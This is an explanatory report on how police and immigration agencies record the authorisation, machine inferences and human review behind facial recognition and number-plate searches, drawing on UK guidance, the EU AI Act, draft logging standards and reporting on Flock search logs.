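# Decision logs and explainability requirements for automated targeting in law enforcement

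## How automated targeting works and where people decide

Automated targeting in law enforcement is the use of software to pick out, match, rank or locate people, vehicles or places for police attention or action. Police forces and immigration agencies use it to find wanted people in a crowd, identify a face in a video, trace a car or choose which address to visit. An inference is a conclusion the system produces from its inputs, such as that two faces match or that someone probably lives at a certain address. It has no effect on anyone until a person acts on it, and that action may be questioning in the street, a search, an arrest or the use of force.

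A decision log is a record that links the stages of one such case. It starts with the authorisation, in which a named person or court permits a particular use of a system, with a stated purpose, scope and period. It then covers the machine's inference, the human review (a person's check of the output before anyone acts on it) and the resulting action. An explanation, by contrast, is a statement of why a system produced an output or what part that output played in a decision.

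### The main forms

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a watchlist, the set of people the system searches for. After an event, an investigator can use retrospective facial recognition to search a database for faces similar to one in a stored image, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Officers in two Welsh forces also use a phone app to photograph a person face to face and check the picture on the spot. Somebody chooses each image submitted through the app or for a retrospective search, but live systems process everyone who walks past, so a single authorisation may cover many thousands of faces.

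Number-plate systems read the plates of passing vehicles, check them against a list of vehicles police are looking for, and usually store each reading with its time and place. Officers can search the stored readings later to work out where a car has been. Risk scoring rates or ranks people or places, often using records of past crimes and arrests, to estimate who may offend or where crime may occur. Officers can't check these forecasts by asking a person's name, as they can with a face match. Address-finding tools, such as the ELITE system at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, combine records to estimate where a person lives now. Police also send remote-controlled robots and drones into places too dangerous for an officer, and some of these machines can apply force. When they do, the software may infer very little, and the important facts are who permitted the force and who triggered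 it.

### One alert in five steps

A police force in England that wants to run live facial recognition outside a busy station must first get approval. Under the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, the national guidance for forces in England and Wales, an authorising officer, normally a superintendent or above, makes the decision and must record it in writing. An inspector may approve an urgent deployment, for instance when a life is in danger, but must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, who then lets the operation continue, changes its terms or stops it. The authorising officer sets the place, time and duration, and needs reasonable grounds to suspect that at least one person on the watchlist will be there. The decision also takes bystanders into account. The College's *Where* (2022) lists hospitals, places of worship, polling stations and schools among the sites where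 people may expect more privacy. The College also wants the authorising officer to be someone other than the chief officer who oversees the force's whole programme and the commander who runs the operation on the street. Immigration Enforcement, which uses live facial recognition at UK ports, has a similar arrangement under its operating procedure, *IE LFR SOP V2.0*, which assigns the written authority to a civil servant at Grade 7, a management grade.

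On the day, the software carries out the second step, the comparison. It detects each face in the video, turns the facial features into a set of numbers called a biometric template, and compares that template with those of the watchlist images. If a passer-by matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes their template immediately. No officer picks the faces, but people still influence the outcome through where they place the cameras and whom they put on the watchlist, which is normally a small selection from a much larger image collection. If somebody leaves a person on the list whom the police no longer want, stopping that person will be a mistake even if the software matches them correctly.

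The third step is the alert. The software gives each pair of face images a similarity score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that a person has set. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system pairs images of two different people, but increases missed matches. The College expects each force to set a target for its false alert rate in policy, so senior officers have chosen a balance between the two errors before the force puts up any cameras.

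The chance that an alert is right depends not only on the score but also on how many people walk past and how many of them are on the watchlist, so a high score does not necessarily mean a high probability that the two images show the same person. The factsheet gives test results from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, for the algorithm that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police use. The algorithm had an 89% chance of picking out a person on the watchlist and, with a watchlist of 10,000 images, at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert. At that worst rate, a crowd of 60,000 would set off about ten false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist were in the crowd, the system would find about nine of them, and any one alert would have a roughly even chance of being wrong. If a hundred were there, about 89 alerts in 99 would be right, though the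 scores on the screen could be the same as before.

According to the factsheet, false alerts in practice have been far rarer than 1 in 6,000, and later figures are consistent with this. They also show that the false alert rate is a poor measure of usefulness. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reported that rail police had scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. In the London borough of Croydon, by contrast, more than 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras during a six-month pilot and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Misses are harder to count because a wanted person who passes without an alert leaves no record to review. Forces can estimate them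 by putting their own staff on a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

The fourth step is human review, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication. An officer on the ground assesses the alert, with help from the system's operator where needed, and decides whether to approach the person. The reviewer should allow for glare, rain, head coverings, lowered faces and the limits of the algorithm. With fixed cameras like those in Croydon, staff monitor the feed remotely while officers wait nearby, so two people in different places may contribute to the same judgement.

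The College defines a "false alert" as one that the operator judges to be wrong from the images alone, and a "confirmed false alert" as one that proves wrong after an officer has approached the person. If an operator mistakenly dismisses a correct alert, it therefore counts as a false alert, and the error is unlikely to be discovered because nobody speaks to the person.

In the fifth step, the officer decides whether to stop the person. An alert does not by itself justify an arrest. According to the factsheet, the officer must have reasonable grounds to think that the person is responsible for an offence and that an arrest is justified. Even a correct match may not lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's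 *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The other 79 stops were not necessarily errors, because a match can establish who somebody is, but the officer still has to find out whether there are grounds for arrest.

Guidance and force policy govern much of this chain, within more general legislation on data protection, equality and human rights. The Metropolitan Police announced in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that a court had found the force's policy compatible with human rights law. The government nonetheless regards the existing requirements as a patchwork. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) committed the government to a statutory framework and a single independent oversight body.

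### Who permitted it, what the machine did, and why

Someone stopped by police after an alert could reasonably ask who permitted the stop, what the software did, and why it produced that output. Public discussion often conflates these questions. For example, the factsheet responds to concerns about fairness partly by stating that facial recognition "is not automated decision making", since officers and trained operators always decide what to do with a match. This claim addresses who decided on the stop, but not what the software reported or why.

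A match can be false even when the deployment was properly authorised, or correct even when nobody had authority to make the search.

A good decision log lets an investigator establish who gave permission and what the software did. The written authority identifies the authorising officer and the grounds. To show what the software did, the log would need at least the two images, the score, the threshold then in force, the time and the software version. The version matters because each algorithm makes its own kind of template. A force that changes algorithm has to generate new templates from the original photographs, and the same pair of images may then score differently.

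None of those entries shows why the software found the two faces alike. "The score passed the threshold" explains the alert, but the score was calculated from numbers that do not correspond in any obvious way to a nose or a jaw. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's law on artificial intelligence, says that "it is often not possible to find out why" an AI system reached a decision or prediction. The remark concerns AI systems in general, and some police tools are simple enough to explain fully. Face matches are hard to explain, even with a reviewer's notes. If an officer writes that both men have the same heavy brow, the note may be an honest account of the officer's own judgement without being a faithful explanation of the match, meaning one that describes what actually produced it.

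Agencies sometimes offer an access log as proof of accountability. An access log records only who opened, searched or shared data, and when, so it is narrower than a decision log. After a retrospective search, it might show that a certain user queried the database at 14:05. An investigator could not learn from that entry alone which candidates the software returned, which of them the operator confirmed, how the investigating officer assessed the match, or whether anyone went to a suspect's door. Retrospective facial recognition also appears to be less well governed than live use. The UK's data protection regulator audited five police forces and found higher compliance rates for live than for retrospective facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

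Forces keep fuller records of live facial recognition, but organise them by deployment. The College's deployment record combines the application, the written authority and a closing report, with the location, legal basis, make-up of the watchlist, statistics and outcomes. To reconstruct one stop, somebody would have to join that record to the logs that commanders and operators kept during the day. They would have to do this quickly, because the College tells forces to delete false alerts as soon as possible and within 31 days at most, and according to the factsheet police destroy the watchlist after each operation. The College chose the 31-day limit to match CCTV retention and to leave people time to ask for their data. Deleting false alerts protects the privacy of people whom the system wrongly picked out, but also removes evidence they might need for a complaint.

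### The two European laws

Two European Union laws set many of the duties to keep such records and explain such outputs. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 protects personal data that police, prosecutors and similar authorities handle to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or carry out sentences. Member states implement it through national legislation, and the UK, then a member, did so in the Data Protection Act 2018. The AI Act of 2024 applies directly and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with separate duties for the provider, which supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Since February 2025 it has banned some practices, including certain predictions that an individual will offend and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places. Annex III of the Act lists many other police uses as high-risk.

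The main duties for those high-risk uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, moved the start for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) expressly lists law enforcement among the uses that benefit. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps updated. The amending Regulation does not change the Law Enforcement Directive.

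The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This grace period also covers further units of the same type and model, so a police force could install more copies of an unchanged system in 2028 and have until August 2030 to make them comply.

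## Recording who authorised the use, and why

A police force authorises a deployment in writing before its cameras scan any face, so the authorisation is the first entry in the decision log. Months later, a complaints investigator or a court may need to work out from that entry whether the authorisation covered a particular search or stop. The table lists the fields they would need, with example entries from an invented deployment outside a railway station.

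| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and rank | Who gave permission, and did they have the power to give it? | A named superintendent who does not command the operation |
| Legal basis | Which law and policy allow this kind of use? | Common law powers, Data Protection Act 2018, current force policy |
| Purpose | What is the use for, and why here and now? | Find people wanted for violent offences; recent intelligence places two of them at the station |
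| Persons and places covered | Whom may the system look for, and where? | Watchlist of 800 people as saved at 08:00; north entrance only |
| Start and expiry | When may the use take place? | Saturday, 10:00 to 16:00 |
| Conditions | What must the users do or avoid? | Put up signs; keep the cameras off the clinic next door |
| Revocation | Has anyone withdrawn or changed the permission, and when? | No change as of 10:00 |

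The approver's name is of little use without the rank or role they held that day. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking authority in transactions between people, organisations and AI agents, requires an approver to hold authority for the exact transaction, because "approval cannot cure a lack of authority". If an inspector had approved the station deployment when there was no emergency, the record would show an approval that fell outside the national guidance. An urgent approval needs one entry for the inspector's approval and the reason for the urgency, and another for the superintendent's later decision.

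The purpose field should include the facts behind the decision as well as its aim, since "locate wanted persons" would fit any deployment. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on decisions in organisations, points out that a record can show who signed without showing which grounds they accepted. It also says an approver should know about the relevant uncertainty and have a real chance to limit or refuse the action. For the station, that would mean recording how old the intelligence was and what false alert rate the superintendent expected. However, extra paperwork can make matters worse if it obscures who holds the authority.

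The authorisation has to identify a particular version of the watchlist and state whether staff may add to it. Naming only "the violent offences watchlist" leaves the scope unclear, because that list might contain 800 people at 08:00 and 815 by lunchtime.

### What "permitted" leaves out

Many computer systems record authority only as "permitted" or "denied". Suppose the log for the station contains an alert at 16:20 marked "permitted", 20 minutes after the authority was due to end. The entry would look the same whether the superintendent had extended the operation at 15:50 or the operator's account had just kept working.

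Janssen (2026) gives a general criterion for this problem in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on the oversight of AI agents. Let D be a yes-or-no finding of fact, such as that the authority was valid at 16:20, and let E be the record. E is sufficient to determine D only if some procedure f exists such that f(E) gives the true value of D in every case within its scope. The two histories of the station alert produce the same E, but D is true in only one of them. Any procedure that reads only E must return the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one. Protecting the log against tampering would not help, because E was inadequate from the start.

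To support such a finding, Janssen argues, a record must contain both a typing and a relation. The typing assigns each event to a legal category, for instance by marking a file as biometric data. The relation connects events in the way the finding depends on, for instance by showing which authority a search ran under. Janssen works through four findings that a bare log, with only the action, the time and a "permitted" mark, cannot support. All four have close equivalents in policing:

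- **Whether protected data left a controlled environment.** A bare log shows that someone sent a file. It would also need the category of the data and the kind of boundary the file crossed, for example number-plate readings going from a city police force to a federal immigration agency.
- **Whether a human was able to intervene.** The log shows that the action went ahead, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop it and enough time to do so.
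- **Whether an information barrier held.** One officer may lawfully search passport photographs and another may lawfully add faces to a watchlist. If a passport photograph then turns up on the watchlist, the possible breach lies in the link between two permitted actions, and the log has to trace the image from one to the other.
- **Whether delegated authority was valid when someone used it.** This requires four facts: somebody granted the authority, nobody had revoked it, the use was within its scope, and it was in force at that instant. A bare log has none of them, only the use itself.

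For the station, the last of these problems is fairly simple to fix. Each alert would include the authorisation's reference number, the watchlist version and the camera's location, and the authorisation would have its own dated history of extensions and withdrawals. An investigator could then check whether the authorisation was in force at 16:20.

Janssen's argument is sound but depends on how little the log records, and Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if real systems already kept the missing information. To test this, Janssen proposes having three panels of experts judge the same cases, one from action logs alone, one from logs that also trace where information came from, and one from records with both legal categories and relations. If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Janssen has not yet reported results.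 The criterion is also only a minimum, since a record with every field filled in may still be false.

Revocation is the hardest of the four facts to prove, because it requires showing that something did not happen. An empty field might mean that nobody withdrew the authority, or that the withdrawal is in an email that never reached the log. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for assessing such gaps. An assessor first establishes which records were due for the action, given what happened, and then whether the search covered every place where those records could be. The result is "complete within scope", "incomplete" or "unknown". If one search finds no record, the result remains "unknown" unless the assessor can show that the search was exhaustive. This is a good reason for a police force to keep all withdrawals in one place. Wu and Zhang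 illustrate the method only with constructed examples about disabling computer accounts.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes a scheme for AI agents in which revocations of permission are signed and logged. The system refuses to proceed if a permission is missing or expired, or if its information about revocations is too old. Someone can approve a refused action afterwards, but only by adding a new entry, so the earlier refusal stays visible. Police records need the same rule for late approvals. If a superintendent backdates an extension to 15:50, the log should show when they entered it as well as when they say they gave it.

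### One approval for one action

Even a complete authorisation can be used for something it did not cover. An officer might get approval to search for the face in one CCTV still and then submit a different still, or repeat the search a month later for another investigation. Several recent proposals try to prevent this by tying each approval to one exact action. They come from work on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as payments on someone's behalf. An agent's action may change between the request and its execution.

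In *Provable Authority*, the approver sees the transaction's important details, warnings and any exceptions, then approves its digest. A digest is a short string that a computer calculates from the full contents of a record, so changing any detail changes the string. Approval applies only to that digest, so a superintendent's approval would not cover a CCTV still swapped in afterwards. The approval also does not change the agent's general permissions, so the same limits apply to the next transaction.

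*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the steps between approval and use. The system first fixes every detail of the proposed action, then checks it against the original request and two layers of policy. The lower layer can add requirements but cannot weaken those of the upper layer. Every required piece of evidence must be valid, which rules out evidence that is missing, expired, of unknown status or in conflict with other evidence. A positive decision does not give power to act, but it can support a separate grant that does. The grant works once and then becomes "consumed", unless it expires or someone revokes it first. The system checks the conditions again when the grant is used.

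Researchers at a Chinese security company tested a small version built for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one success. In another 100 trials, they ran a revocation and a use of the grant at the same time, and every trial ended in a valid state. These tests show that the rules can run as software, but they do not establish that the evidence is true or that no other route to the action exists, and the researchers do not claim otherwise.

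*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), from the same company, covers the other routes. It separates permission to take an action from the power to cause it, and examines which groups of people or systems could together cause it, including through updates, recovery procedures and overrides. In a model of the company's own protocol, the ordinary route required five independently controlled parts of the system to cooperate, but a route through replacing a security certificate required only three. A police force could examine a search tool in the same way. If an administrator can run searches from a maintenance account, even a perfect set of approvals will describe only the searches made through the normal approval process.

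A single-use grant would suit a retrospective search quite well, since the search involves one image, one database and one investigation. It would not suit live facial recognition, because the superintendent approves the operation before anyone knows who will pass the cameras. The approval can cover only the watchlist, place and hours, and the log then has to link each alert to that approval.

Such designs are still unusual even in the field they come from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that people should be able to trace an agent's consequential actions to a human, confine them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably allowed all three.

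### Who has to approve, and how soon

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, for law enforcement in public places, with three groups of exceptions: searching for particular victims or missing people, preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious offences. A member state must pass national legislation before its police can rely on these exceptions. A court or an independent administrative authority must also authorise each use in advance, and its decision is binding. It must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and the people it covers are limited to what is strictly necessary. These criteria are close to the fields in the table above, so a force that applied properly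 would already have most of an authorisation record.

In a justified emergency, police may start without authorisation but must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. The deadline applies to the request, so an operation could last longer than a day before anyone outside the police has ruled on it. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the data, results and outputs. The log should show when the use began, why it could not wait, when the request and the decision were made, and when any deletion took place.

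Article 26(10) sets looser rules for searches after the event. When investigators use such a system in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, the deployer must obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. The deployer must request authorisation beforehand or, without undue delay, within 48 hours. If the request is refused, the deployer must stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to its use. The Article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence and requires police to document each use in the case file.

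However, police need no authorisation when they first try to identify a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective, verifiable facts that have a direct link to the crime. This large exemption would plausibly cover running a CCTV still of an unknown burglar through a database of custody photographs, which is the most familiar use of retrospective facial recognition. The approval rule would matter more for later searches, such as those for other footage of a suspect the police have already named. It is also one of the delayed high-risk duties, so it will not apply until December 2027, whereas the ban in Article 5 is already in force.

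In England and Wales, guidance rather than statute allows a superintendent to approve live facial recognition without going to a court. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office asked whether legislation should require more senior approval for some uses, and whether police should sometimes need permission from an independent body. It suggested that the level of approval should depend on the seriousness of the harm, the location, the origin of the data, the number of faces and the urgency.

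The consultation also described an existing arrangement closer to outside approval. When police cannot identify someone from their own records, they can ask Home Office staff to search passport and immigration photographs. The staff must be satisfied that the search is in the public interest, proportionate and likely to work, that less intrusive methods have failed, and that they can lawfully share the result. The Home Office asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should approve these requests in future, and which of them should review the search records.

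Some respondents wanted much stricter rules. Liberty called for independent authorisation and a short statutory list of purposes, modelled on the AI Act. In its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, warned against copying the Act because it considers the safeguards vague and easy to circumvent. It wants to ban live facial recognition altogether. If Parliament allows exceptions, it wants an independent body to approve or refuse each request and publish the numbers. Gikay (2026) proposed keeping internal approval but adding independent authorisation for specified deployments that need closer scrutiny.

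Gikay's proposal seems the most workable for retrospective searches. British forces run over 800 of these a day on the national database alone, and a body that had to approve every one would have little time for the difficult cases. Live deployments are far fewer and each covers many more people, so workload is a weaker reason against requiring approval for each one. A superintendent may scrutinise their own force's operation honestly, but someone outside the force could refuse it more easily, and the public would find that refusal easier to trust.

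The government has not yet settled the rules on authorisation. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced that legislation would require facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that police use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present" in the area. That sounds weaker than the current guidance, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that someone on the watchlist will be there, though the bill may be worded differently from the press release. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, and a statutory code of practice would set standards for all forces. The announcement did not say who would have to approve a deployment.

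William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which accountability rules would go into primary legislation and which into the code. He had seen forces work differently at recent deployments. The government intends to legislate through a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament when he published the statement.

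### The reason field and the UK's decision to drop it

An authorisation covers a planned use, but police also make a vast number of routine database searches that no superintendent approves individually. For these searches, the only record of purpose may be the reason field, where the user states why they made the search or shared the data.

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires logs of six kinds of operation: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must "make it possible to establish the justification" as well as the date and time, and must identify the user and any recipient as far as possible. Recital 57, part of the explanatory preamble, says that the identity of the person who looked at the data should make it possible to establish the justification. The Directive does not require that person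 to type a reason. If the log identifies a detective and the duty system shows which burglary that detective was investigating, the two records together might be enough, but they would be less helpful for someone who works on 30 cases at once.

The UK copied the requirement into section 62 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and then removed it. Section 82 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Logging of law enforcement processing*, deleted the words "justification for, and" from the provisions on consultation and disclosure, with effect from 20 August 2025. According to *What is logging?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the log must still record the date and time, identify who consulted or disclosed the data as far as possible, and name the recipient of a disclosure. The duty to log all six kinds of operation remains.

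The government argued that recording a justification did little to catch wrongdoing, because someone who looks up a neighbour or a former partner is unlikely to give the true reason. It also considered the entries a burden because officers had to type them by hand. When the bill was introduced, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in *New data laws unveiled to improve public services and boost UK economy by £10 billion* (2024) that dropping the manual entries could save up to 1.5 million hours of police time and about £42.8 million a year.

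Statewatch wants the government to reverse the change as part of any new law on facial recognition. Its submission says the amendment removes "the requirement to maintain logs", which overstates the loss, though it is still significant. An auditor can see that an officer searched for a particular person at 14:05, but the law no longer ensures that the log will help establish why. A force can still ask for reasons under its own policy, and the search must still be lawful.

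### What the Flock search logs reveal

The government's argument rests partly on a claim about what people write when a system prompts them for a reason. The best evidence comes from the United States, where Flock Safety, a private company, runs a network of number-plate cameras that thousands of police agencies share. Officers enter a reason when they search the network. Campaigners and journalists have obtained the logs through public records requests.

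*How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters and Activists* (2025), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches in connection with protests, and for many of these searches the only reason entered was "protest". Some may have concerned real crimes at a demonstration, but a one-word entry is not enough to tell. The analysis also relied on the reasons users entered, so it would have missed a search for a protester's car labelled "investigation". EFF's total is therefore better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

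Other entries were more explicit. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (2025), from the news site 404 Media, identified more than 4,000 searches by state and local police that appeared to relate to immigration enforcement, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement had no contract with Flock. *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman Who Got an Abortion* (2025), from the same site, reported that an officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras and given the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff said that the woman's family feared for her safety, but the officer's entry gave a better account of the search. EFF later obtained documents showing that deputies had opened a death investigation into the fetus and had discussed with prosecutors whether they could charge the woman.

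These officers recorded revealing reasons because they apparently saw nothing wrong with them. The government's argument concerns a different kind of user, who knows that a search is improper and conceals it. *The Wichita Eagle* reported in 2024 that a police chief in Kansas had used Flock cameras 164 times to track a former girlfriend and had given false reasons. The reason field did not stop the chief, and an auditor who read the entries one at a time might have believed them. However, someone can check a false reason. If an officer claims to be looking for a missing child, there should be a report of one. Without the entry, the officer can wait until someone asks and then choose the explanation that best fits the evidence.

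The field therefore seems poor at deterring deliberate abuse but good at exposing uses that an agency tolerates and the public might not. Tolerated misuse can affect far more people, but the government's case for removing the requirement addresses only deliberate abuse.

After these reports, Flock added filters to block searches if the stated reason, such as immigration or abortion, would make the search illegal in the state where the cameras were. It also added a menu of offence types and let agencies require a case number. The filters may stop some unlawful searches, but they also give users an obvious motive to enter a different reason, which could make the log less accurate.

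Free text revealed the purpose of the Texas search, but only because the officer was frank. It also lets users enter "investigation" as a reason, and the entries are hard to count because users misspell words and abbreviate them in different ways. With a drop-down list, the officer would probably have picked "death investigation" or "missing person". Either would have looked respectable in an audit, and nobody reading the log would have learned about the abortion. But lists make it easy to compare agencies or notice that an officer only ever selects "other".

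A case number is useful mainly because it links the search to a file with a complainant, an investigating officer and a history. An auditor could use that file to check whether the car had anything to do with the case. This works only if the system verifies that the number exists and someone reads a sample of the files; otherwise users can enter any digits or reuse an old number. Some legitimate searches happen before a case exists, for example in the first minutes after a child disappears. Those need an emergency option and a deadline for adding the number later, similar to an inspector's urgent approval of live facial recognition.

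The best record would probably combine a case number that the computer checks, an offence type chosen from a list, and one short sentence on how the person or vehicle relates to the case. If officers started the search from the case file, the software could fill in the first two, which would meet much of the government's objection about typing. Officers would still have to write the sentence themselves, which an honest officer could do quickly, while a dishonest one would have to invent a connection to the case.

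## Recording what the machine inferred

Once an authorised search or deployment begins, the software's inferences form the next part of the decision log. To check an inference later, an investigator needs to know what image or data the software received, what it compared that input with, how staff had configured it, and everything it returned. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is the most specific legal rule on these records, but it requires much less than an investigator would need.

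### The four items in Article 12

The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the text of the rule. Every high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to oversee it in use. Beyond that, providers largely decide for themselves what to log. For remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, the Article adds four minimum items:

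- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system checked
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the people who verified the results

Risk-scoring and address-finding tools come only under the general duty, and none of these rules will apply before December 2027.

If a detective runs a CCTV still through a database of custody photographs, an investigator could use the four items to establish when the search took place, which database the detective used, which still led to the match and who checked the result. The investigator could not establish the software version, the threshold, the similarity scores, or how many other people the software had suggested. A defence lawyer would want to know who the first thirteen candidates on a ranked list were if the operator picked the fourteenth.

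It is also unclear what counts as a "match" in a retrospective search. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains that such a search usually has two settings: the number of candidates to return and the threshold they must pass. Without a threshold, the software returns a full list even if the person in the still is not in the database. A provider could treat every such search as leading to a match, or only those in which an operator confirmed a candidate. On the second reading, the log would contain no input data for a search in which the operator rejected every candidate.

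The quality of the image and any changes to it matter too. The software that British police use to search the Police National Database lets an operator mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again. The laboratory did this for 28 images in its test, mostly because the first result looked wrong. In a police case, the log would need to include both runs, because adjusting a picture until a plausible suspect appears is different from accepting the first list.

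Searches that find nothing belong in the log for a similar reason, and also because they count toward the denominator of error rates. The laboratory defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone above the threshold. Nobody can calculate that share from a log containing only searches that produced a match.

Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything, because a live system that stored every passer-by's face would do more harm than the missing records would. In live use, a count of faces is enough for most purposes. In a retrospective search, police already hold the still image as part of an investigation, so logging an unsuccessful search adds little intrusion.

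### What the draft standards add

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the two standards covering logging were still drafts. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for public enquiry on 28 May. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

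The European standards committee CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its edition of the international one on 14 June 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties begin. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let drafts go straight to publication if the enquiry vote was positive, so CEN may be able to skip the formal vote.

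CEN's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes a log entry as a combination of a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. Ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, such as a user overriding an output, can each trigger an entry. The draft also requires logging functions to let people trace connections between entries where this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. A police system that did this could connect an alert to the operator's decision about it.

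VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps as information to record, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These entries would help an engineer investigate a crash, but they are less helpful for policing because a false face match causes no crash. The software has compared two images and reported a high score, as its designers intended.

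The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes closer to what an investigator needs. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen, which could cover a search with no result. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning in enough detail to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That verification would be difficult without a record of the version.

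However, this kind of traceability concerns whether the product worked as approved. A police force could prove that its software was the approved version, used for its intended purpose, and still be unable to show why it stopped a particular man. For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on the same four subjects as Article 12: the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the reviewers.

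### A record of one alert at Holyhead

A published summary of a deployment can contain much less than a full record. In November 2025, UK Immigration Enforcement tried out live facial recognition at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives one row of figures for each session. An 11-minute session on the evening of 27 November produced one alert.

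The table below expands that row into a record of the alert. Entries marked "published" come from the Home Office, while those marked "illustrative" are invented and do not describe the real person or system.

| Entry | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Place and session | Holyhead, 27 November 2025, 20:24 to 20:35 | Published |
| Authorisation | Reference HH-031, with its history of changes | Illustrative |
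| Cameras in use | 2 | Published |
| Camera that raised the alert | Camera 2, foot-passenger exit | Illustrative |
| Time of alert | 20:29:14 | Illustrative |
| Software | Matcher 4.2, template format 7 | Illustrative |
| Threshold | 0.64 | Published |
| Origin of threshold | Set by the programme lead on 3 November | Illustrative |
| Watchlist size | 4,867 images | Published |
| Watchlist version | Saved at 18:10 that day, with a digest of its contents | Illustrative |
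| Image from the camera | Stored frame, face turned slightly left, some glare | Illustrative |
| Image from the watchlist | Entry W-2208, photograph taken in 2019 | Illustrative |
| Similarity score | 0.71 | Illustrative |
| Next-best candidate | Entry W-0417, score 0.52 | Illustrative |
| Faces seen | 450 | Published |
| Outcome | 1 positive alert, 1 positive intervention, no arrest | Published |

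The published entries show where and when the session took place, how selective the system was, and how many faces it processed to produce one alert. They also show that officials counted the alert as correct and that nobody was arrested. This information is useful to members of the public deciding whether such deployments are worthwhile.

The person whom officers approached might ask whether the watchlist photograph really showed them, whether it was out of date, whether their score had barely passed the threshold, or whether someone else on the list had scored almost as highly. These questions cannot be answered from the row, but they could be answered from the full record. To find out whether they should have been on the list at all, the person would also need the authorisation and the watchlist's own records.

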